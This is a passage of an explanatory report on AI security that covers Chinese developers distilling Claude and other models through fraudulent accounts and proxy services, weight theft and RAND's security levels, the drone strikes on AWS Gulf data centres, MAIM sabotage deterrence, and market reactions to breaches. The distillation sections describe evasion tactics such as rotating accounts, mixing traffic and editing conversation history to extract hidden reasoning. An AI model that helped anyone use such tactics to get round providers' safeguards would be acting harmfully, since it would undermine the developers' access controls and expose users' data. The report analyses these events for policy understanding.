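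The teacher model can also score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is useful when no simple program can check the work. The teacher's most useful answers include the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to the result, because the student can learn a method from it. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, so copiers try to get the models to write it out.

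### Where ordinary practice ends

Developers often distil their own models, and even the American agencies that accuse China recognise the technique as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

Whether a campaign is illicit depends on how the copier gets the model's answers and what the provider allows. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission for that use. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that uses Claude breaks the rules even if it never trains a model on the output.

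The law on unauthorised distillation is less settled than the accusations of theft suggest, and breaking a contract is not necessarily theft. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover the practice. The methods used to gain access are easier to condemn, because they would be wrong whatever the copier used the model for. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes accounts opened with false identities and stolen credit cards, and access keys taken from legitimate companies.

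American developers are also in an awkward position when they argue that learning from someone else's work is theft. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and agents that use tools.

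DeepSeek made under 1% of the requests, but the number of requests is a poor guide to what a company learned. DeepSeek still made thirty times as many requests as there were o1 answers in the Shanghai project, and it chose them well. It had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. It also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to avoid such subjects.

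The developers used proxy services, which resell access to American models to people who cannot buy it directly. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service replaced it.

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not be suspicious for a busy programmer. The similarity between accounts was more revealing, with hundreds of them sending tens of thousands of nearly identical requests. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronized activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half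 its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it supports the chip export controls that the accusation helps to justify. But that month OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models (Defense One, 2026), and Google described similar attempts on Gemini (Just Security).

### Larger campaigns and other people's conversations

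In June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. By September the figure was 151 million for May to July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of about one per account every 100 seconds.

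Anthropic's September report also described harm to third parties. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on its replies. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and "state-affiliated actors". Other developers secretly passed their users' requests to Claude, so customers who thought they were using a Chinese model might have been using Claude. Chinese developers may therefore have sent confidential Chinese material to an American company.

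Proxy services also save their customers' conversations without permission and sell the transcripts to developers. If the insurer from the earlier example bought discounted access to Claude through one of these services, its staff's questions about claims could end up in another company's training data without anyone attacking the insurer or Anthropic.

### The American government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, numbered NSTM-4 according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Its author, the president's science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios, blamed foreign organisations, most of them in China, for distilling models on an industrial scale, but named no companies. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences.

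The NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory on 8 September. The table combines the accounts in CyberScoop and in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

| Company | Models it allegedly copied from | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Reasoning, legal work and agents |
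| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering and mathematics for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training data for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Programming and agents for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state control. AsiaOne describes Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general,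 as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to copy American models.

The advisory from three intelligence and security agencies carries more weight than a single competitor's account, but part of its evidence seems to come from the companies themselves. It repeats the detail about MiniMax changing targets within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures about proxy networks.

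According to SecureWorld, the agencies tied the campaign to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and listed Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the sources. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three American models came out. Their answers could have improved later versions of V3 and R1 but cannot explain the original releases that startled investors, though answers from older American models might.

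### What China and the companies replied

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

China's commerce ministry replied more fully, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a common and neutral practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the U.S. government acted against Chinese firms. The ministry has a point about the technique, as the American agencies concede, but its statement did not address the fake accounts.

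Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. American officials had raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, where, according to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. It made no concrete commitments.

### What a campaign costs

A rough calculation shows why distillation is attractive. Assume that each of the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure produced 2,000 tokens of output, and that the copier paid $15 per million tokens:

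16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 × $15 = $480,000

The length and the price are both assumed, and the total excludes the cost of the questions. If long agent sessions raised the average to 10,000 tokens, the total would be $2.4 million. It could also be much lower, because proxy services charge a fraction of the official price and the companies allegedly shared bulk subscriptions among their staff. On the original assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million.

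OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The assumed $480,000 is less than 0.5% of that, and newer frontier models have probably cost far more. But OpenAI got a working model for its money, while the copier gets a large collection of answers and still needs a capable student model to train on them. If the student had already learned from 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the 32 billion copied tokens would add only 0.2%. The copier would have had to collect the ordinary text and pay for the chips to process it.

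A fairer comparison is with the cost of paying people for such answers. Even at $10 each, 16 million answers would cost $160 million, and a lawyer or an experienced programmer would charge more per answer. The copier also avoids some of the failed experiments that the original developer ran while improving the teacher model.

The American agencies made a similar argument against DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, calling it misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. Adding the price of the copied answers would probably change the figure little, since even ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 at $15 per million. Adding a share of what American companies spent on their models would raise it greatly. That would be a reasonable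 way to measure how much DeepSeek benefited from their work, but no company calculates its own costs that way.

### What happened when American companies blocked the copiers

Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes one called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee approved a bill in April that would authorise sanctions.

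The safeguards may have worked. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind schedule, partly because distillation had become harder. A delay to a real product is better evidence of a teacher model's value than a count of exchanges, but this evidence is thin because it comes from one unnamed person and concerns one model. That same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that the company says matches models three or four times its size.

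Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A developer that blocks distillation may therefore protect its own model without protecting the American lead, unless its competitors do the same. ASIS International cites a House committee's finding that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and foreign middlemen after an earlier round of restrictions. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, published in July, Uren (2026) was already pessimistic about the whole effort to stop distillation.

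Stronger measures could also affect honest customers. The American agencies recommend that providers give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, for example with shallower reasoning. They advise against telling the account holder, who would otherwise switch to another account. An insurer that sends the same carefully written prompt with each of 50,000 claims could look much like a copier. If the provider mistook it for one, the insurer would unknowingly be paying for a degraded model. The Next Web and SecureWorld both raise this problem, and SecureWorld notes that any heavy user may now wonder whether they are being given worse answers.

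### How much of the American lead moves

The lead lost to distillation is the difference between two gaps:

lost lead = (gap without distillation) − (gap with distillation)

Only the current American lead can be measured, not what the lead would have been without distillation. Digital Watch reported that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. If the gap would have been a year without distillation, copying shortened it by four months, but if it would have been nine months, copying shortened it by only one. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither has published an estimate of the gap without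 distillation.

Frequent new releases limit what a copier can gain. A copier cannot query a model before its release, and it then needs time to collect answers, train its own model on them and test the result. Moonshot's major releases have usually come six months apart. If an American company releases a better model every three months, a copier on Moonshot's schedule will often be two models behind, however quickly it starts collecting answers. It could close more of the gap by training its existing model on each new model's answers, which may be why MiniMax changed targets so fast.

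The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in September, saying that China distils American models and so "can never get ahead". That would be true of a company that only imitated, but a student model can also be trained on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, and rewarded for solutions its teacher would have missed. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. Still, the Shanghai researchers shared some of Bessent's doubts, warning that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

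Kratsios made a related point in the April memorandum, writing that distilled models do not match the performance of the originals, although they can seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. He added that foreign developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results as American defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Z.AI's delay gives his prediction some support. But the memorandum was also meant to deter copying, which suggests that the government did not consider the copies worthless.

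A copied model can reduce the original developer's income even if it performs worse. An insurer that only wants a model to sort claims by type may prefer one that is eight months behind and much cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been gaining American users partly because of its price, according to ABC News. Copying can therefore reduce American developers' income even if no one loses trust in American AI. The copier benefits most when the American model is so good that everyone wants its answers.

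Chips may limit Chinese developers more than access to teacher models does. The American company's chips process the questions in a distillation campaign, but the copier needs its own chips to train the student model and serve customers. On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027. AsiaOne argues that distillation could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on American work. Anthropic thinks distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because a developer with fewer chips can make less use of what it copies. Both can be right, since a developer that distils can do more with each chip but still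 needs chips.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the complete model, including skills that distillation might miss. The thief could run it without paying the developer or having the developer monitor its use, and could remove its safeguards with further training. Distillation produces a rougher and narrower copy, but the copier can repeat the process whenever the developer releases a new model. Stolen weights go out of date unless the thief can steal the next set too, and they don't include the training methods needed to make a successor.

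The files are large but manageable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, a quarter of what the hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor. At 100 megabytes per second, copying it would take less than three hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than eleven days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic adopted such limits in 2025. They do nothing to stop distillation, because the answers used for it leave through the same connection as the answers sent to every other customer.

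Thieves can also steal the knowledge needed to build a model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies. He had copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

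The files Ding stole did not include a model's weights, but they could have been more useful than weights in the long run, because a Chinese company that could run large clusters of chips as well as Google could train many models of its own. However, someone would still have had to build a working supercomputer from the description, and the conviction did not depend on anyone having done so. The case also shows that defending only against hackers is not enough, because Ding was an employee with permission to read many of the files he stole.

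### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of protection. Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
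| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are a framework for planning, and a company cannot prove it has reached one just by listing its precautions. The budgets date from before AI could do much of a hacker's work. If AI now lets one person do the work of ten, a company might need level 3 defences against attackers who once belonged to level 2.

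On RAND's figures, a routine operation by an intelligence service costs up to $10 million, far less than training a frontier model. A state would therefore have good reason to try to steal one even if it expected most attempts to fail. If one attempt in five succeeded, each stolen model would cost up to $50 million on average, about half of what GPT-4 cost to train. Distillation is cheaper still and needs no break-in, so a company content with an approximate copy has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

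The developers' published commitments stopped short of the highest levels. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other outside attackers, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically targeted the company. That is nearer to RAND's third level than its fourth. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's second level for a model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the fourth for one that could fully automate AI research. Google presented these levels as targets for future models, not as a description of its existing defences.

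## The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, March 2026

Unlike copying a model, a physical attack can stop the computers the model runs on. On 1 and 2 March 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), this was probably the first deliberate wartime attack on data centres from the air.

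### What failed

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions, three of them in the Middle East. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, so data passes between them with very little delay. A customer can run the same program in two zones and keep its data in both, so that if one zone fails, the other takes over.

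The first strike hit an AWS zone in the Emirates at about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, late afternoon in Dubai. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts it before sunrise, but the 4:30 a.m. that AWS reported was in American Pacific time. AWS's early account, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, mentioned only "objects" that had caused "sparks and fire". The fire department shut off the power, including the generators. A second Emirati zone also failed, and early the next morning AWS began investigating errors in Bahrain. According to The Stack, the company took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible. Drones had hit both Emirati sites directly, and one had landed near the site in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

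The Emirates region had lost two of its three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two. AWS's notices, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), list problems with rented servers, file storage, databases and the website customers use to control them. TahawulTech reported that customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region on 2 March. Customers who had planned to move to the surviving zone in an emergency therefore could not do so.

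The large banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* also names the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride and delivery app. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, warned customers in the region that they might be unable to sign in. None of these reports gives the number of failed payments or the customers' losses. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the effects as global as well as regional. However, Chan found them localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software faults, and the customers named in the press mostly served the Gulf.

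### Independent and linked failures

Availability zones protect customers well against faults that strike one site at a time, such as a fire or a broken generator. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long failure in any given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two zones fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Now add a 2% chance each year of a war in which an enemy attacks all three zones and has a 70% chance of disabling each one. If that war happens, the chance of losing at least two zones is

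3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

| Event in a given year | Ordinary faults only | With the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| A particular zone fails | 1% | 2.4% |
| At least two zones fail | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| All three zones fail | 0.0001% | 0.7% |

The risk of war slightly more than doubles the danger to any one zone, but it makes losing two zones about fifty times as likely. An engineer who checked each zone's reliability separately would miss most of the danger. Adding a fourth zone nearby would reduce the chance of losing every copy only from 0.7% to 0.5%, while adding a copy in Europe with its own independent 1% risk would reduce it to about 0.007%.

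The surviving zones also need enough spare capacity. If three zones each run at two-thirds of capacity, any two are just enough to handle all the work. If only one survives, it can handle only half.

AWS advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia, depending partly on their "data residency requirements", the rules about where data must be kept. These rules can make data less safe in wartime. A bank barred from storing customers' records abroad can keep copies in several zones at home, but it cannot put a copy out of the enemy's reach.

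### Iran's reason and the American military

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS declined to comment. The explanation does not fully fit the first attack, because the two direct hits were in the Emirates. Iran's later attacks on Bahrain make a deliberate campaign there more plausible.

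The American military uses AWS, and Kahn reports that this includes running Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* specifies an unclassified version of the model. But AWS has many regions, and no published evidence shows that this work ran in the damaged buildings. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in the United States, although the strikes may have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data. While the harm to civilians is well established, the military benefit to Iran is unknown because the American military did not disclose whether its operations had suffered.

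### Repairs and further attacks

AWS at first expected repairs to take at least a day. On 24 March w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) described reports of a second disruption in Bahrain. Iran struck an AWS facility there again on 1 April, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). That day MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, reported that the databases in Bahrain no longer worked. Customers could not move them or restore them from backups held there.

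At the end of April, AWS said that recovery in the Emirates would take several months. The disruption affected 37 services, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The ceasefire then in effect did not last. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded three more strikes on two Bahraini data centres between 18 and 24 July, ICT Business reported. Iran said it had destroyed an Amazon site. Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at both data centres but not how severe it was, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

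On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where damage across several zones exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had worked normally in early March. It gave no date for reopening.

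Status pages do not reliably show how long the disruption lasted. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days. MongoDB marked *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) "resolved" on 3 September, but said in a note below the label that the problem was continuing and that it had changed the label to make the page easier to use.

AWS said most customers had resumed work in its other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, so the company kept much of their business. It waived all usage charges in the Emirates for March. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*, citing Forbes, puts the cost of customer credits at about $150 million. That is less than 0.4% of AWS's second-quarter revenue of $42.2 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The $150 million excludes the ruined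 buildings and equipment and customers' own losses. Moneywise reports that insurance did not pay for the damage. A war exclusion is much easier to apply to a drone strike than to NotPetya.

### Plans for AI campuses in the Gulf

The Gulf states had been attracting AI companies with cheap energy and plentiful money. The largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of it. OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The strikes may explain part of the delay, but the lease had already gone unsigned for more than nine months when the war began.

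The Emirates is considering underground data centres. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official quoted by Kahn, suggested that sites in the region might need missile defences. Existing security is mostly fences, guards and cameras, which keep out intruders. An attacker from the air can force the computers to shut down without hitting them, by destroying enough of the cooling equipment outside. A five-gigawatt campus would need a great deal of this equipment, and computers buried underground would still have to be cooled.

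### Chip manufacture in Taiwan

AWS could offer its Gulf customers another region, but the AI industry has no comparable substitute for Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips in 2019, according to a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips that TSMC makes, so a customer who buys from two of them may still depend on the same factories. TSMC has begun production in Arizona and said in 2025 that about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. That would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an earthquake, a blockade or a war could still interrupt several Taiwanese factories at once, and replacements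 would take years to build. Existing chips would keep working, so at first AI services would only stop growing. China would also suffer if it lost access to foreign chips and equipment, which gives it a reason for restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centres could help prevent a dangerous AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that built AI far more capable than people might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every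 state expected this, none would try to race ahead alone.

The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could attack the project's power supply or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they recommend agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals verify what a project is doing.

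A simplified calculation shows what the threat depends on. A state gains from sabotage if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the rival project would otherwise succeed, *s* is the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* is the loss the state would suffer if the project succeeded, and *C* is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. If *q* is 10% and *s* is 50%, sabotage is worthwhile only if its cost is below 5% of the feared loss.

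A rival will find *q* hard to estimate. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. A breakthrough in training methods might not change the building at all. Spies could learn more from employees or internal messages, so the proposal works best when AI companies are somewhat easy to spy on. Better security would protect the weights from theft but could also make *q* harder for a frightened rival to estimate. Inspections might ease this conflict if they revealed a project's purpose without exposing its weights, but the states would first have to agree to them.

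Escalation affects *C*. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM may require a state to attack first, on uncertain intelligence about a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The United States or China might treat the bombing of a data centre on its soil as the start of a war, and both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke a war, but it is a weak warning if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault. The Gulf strikes are little guide to the risk of escalation, because Iran was already at war when it launched them. They suggest, however, that a campus in a third country would be a tempting target, since an attacker could damage American AI projects without striking American territory.

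Dispersed computing lowers *s*. AWS lost most of its capacity in two regions, yet most of the affected customers resumed work elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise keep copies of its weights on several continents, so that it would lose computing power and time, but not the model, if one campus were destroyed. Spreading a single training run across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is one reason companies still build enormous campuses. An attacker might therefore delay the next model while leaving the current one in service. Stopping a well-supplied project for good could require repeated attacks on many sites, and each attack would increase the risk of retaliation.

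## Whether security failures reduce trust, investment and the use of AI

Attackers have repeatedly broken into AI suppliers, so the first step of the four-step argument is well supported. The next two steps are that people then trust AI less and therefore use it less. Share prices, sales and surveys offer some evidence, but none measures trust directly. On average, investors react only mildly to a breach, and customers who say they will leave often stay. Americans' use of AI at work kept rising in 2026.

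### How an event study works

If a company's shares fall 3% on the day it reports a break-in, some of the fall may have nothing to do with the break-in, because the whole market may have dropped. An event study estimates what the shares would have done anyway. The researcher looks at a long run of ordinary days to see how the shares usually move with the market, then calculates

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

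where β is how strongly the shares follow the market and α is their average drift. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. If the market falls 1%, its shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%, or $180 million for a company worth $10 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors may need time to digest it.

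A fall in a company's share price after a break-in reflects what investors expect the break-in to cost the company. That includes repairs, fines and lawsuits as well as lost customers, so the fall is not a measure of lost trust. It also excludes harm to anyone other than the shareholders.

### A small average loss

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) examined 167 incidents at 73 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. The firms' shares lost between 0.7% and 0.9% on average over three days, close to what earlier studies had found. But after two corrections, the loss was no longer statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it.

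One correction is needed because shares that tend to move together provide less information than the same number of unrelated shares. It widens the margin of error by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of firms and *r* is the average correlation between their unexplained returns. The main test used 48 firms with an average correlation of only 0.012, which still widens the margin by about 25%. The other correction, which had a larger effect, allows for share prices swinging more than usual around an incident.

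Data breaches cost firms 1.3% of their value on average, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues found no clear effect of ransomware on firm value.

The effect of a security failure may also depend on the company's size. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 reports that companies filed under an American rule requiring them to disclose serious incidents. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell 3.1% on average. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.5%, while those in larger companies rose 0.4%. Block did not subtract the market's movements, so these figures are rougher than those from an event study, but the gap between small and large companies is wide. A breach may hurt a start-up that sells AI tools more than it would hurt Google.

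Researchers disagree about how long breaches hurt share prices. *Do security breaches matter?*, a study of breaches from 2005 to 2017, found that shares typically fell just before the media announcement and rose just after it, often by more than they had lost. The advisory firm ISS found the opposite pattern in 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people. According to Mishra, the affected companies' shares kept pace with the market on the first day but were 4.9% behind it after 251 trading days, about a year.

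The ISS result is weaker than it looks. Its price data ended in December 2024, so the one-year figure can include almost no incidents from 2024. More than half of the incidents were at financial and health companies, which may have lagged for other reasons. When ISS compared health companies only with one another, the gap reached about 8% but shrank to 2% by the 299th day. ISS also sells cyber-risk ratings of companies, so it benefits if investors worry about breaches.

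The largest figure in circulation, from the insurance broker Aon, is a 27% average loss of shareholder value. Insurance Business' *Cyber events tied to shareholder losses* indicates that the figure describes incidents that grew into reputational crises, so it is a reasonable guide to a very bad outcome but not to an ordinary breach.

Sales and deposits are better evidence about customers. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. This suggests that a breach can drive customers away from a particular company. But people who move their savings to another bank still use banks. Similarly, NotPetya's victims lost business to other shipping and delivery firms.

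Investors may get used to breaches. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* found that companies lost $309 million in market value on the day the news broke, and that first-time victims lost more than companies attacked repeatedly. If AI breaches follow the same pattern, later ones may alarm investors less even when they do as much harm.

### The Snowden disclosures and American cloud companies

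In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. One programme, PRISM, collected foreigners' communications from American companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple. Foreign customers now had a strong reason to distrust American cloud services, and analysts tried to forecast how much business American providers would lose.

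The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that August that American cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years. For the lower estimate it assumed they would lose 10% of the foreign market, and for the higher one 20%. It drew on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the loss across the whole industry could reach $180 billion.

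The cloud companies' losses seem to have been much smaller. Forrester estimated in 2015 that lost cloud revenue would total only about $500 million between 2014 and 2016, partly because customers were encrypting their own data instead of leaving. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That growth would be hard to reconcile with 56% of foreign customers turning away, though Amazon might have grown faster without the disclosures.

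ITIF disagreed that the damage had been small, and argued in 2015 that the total would probably exceed $35 billion once other technology companies' losses were included. Some companies certainly lost business. The German government ended a contract with the American telephone company Verizon in 2014. Reuters reported that China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The Chinese case fits the last step of the four-step argument, because a rival state's own suppliers stood to gain. But China already wanted to replace foreign technology, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Snowden.

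Customers who say they distrust a provider don't always buy a more protected service, as Microsoft found in Germany. In 2015 it announced a separate German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data. Many customers worried about American surveillance had asked for such a service, but it cost more and offered fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary one. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018 and opened ordinary data centres in Germany instead. Evidently, too few customers would accept a higher price and fewer features for the added protection.

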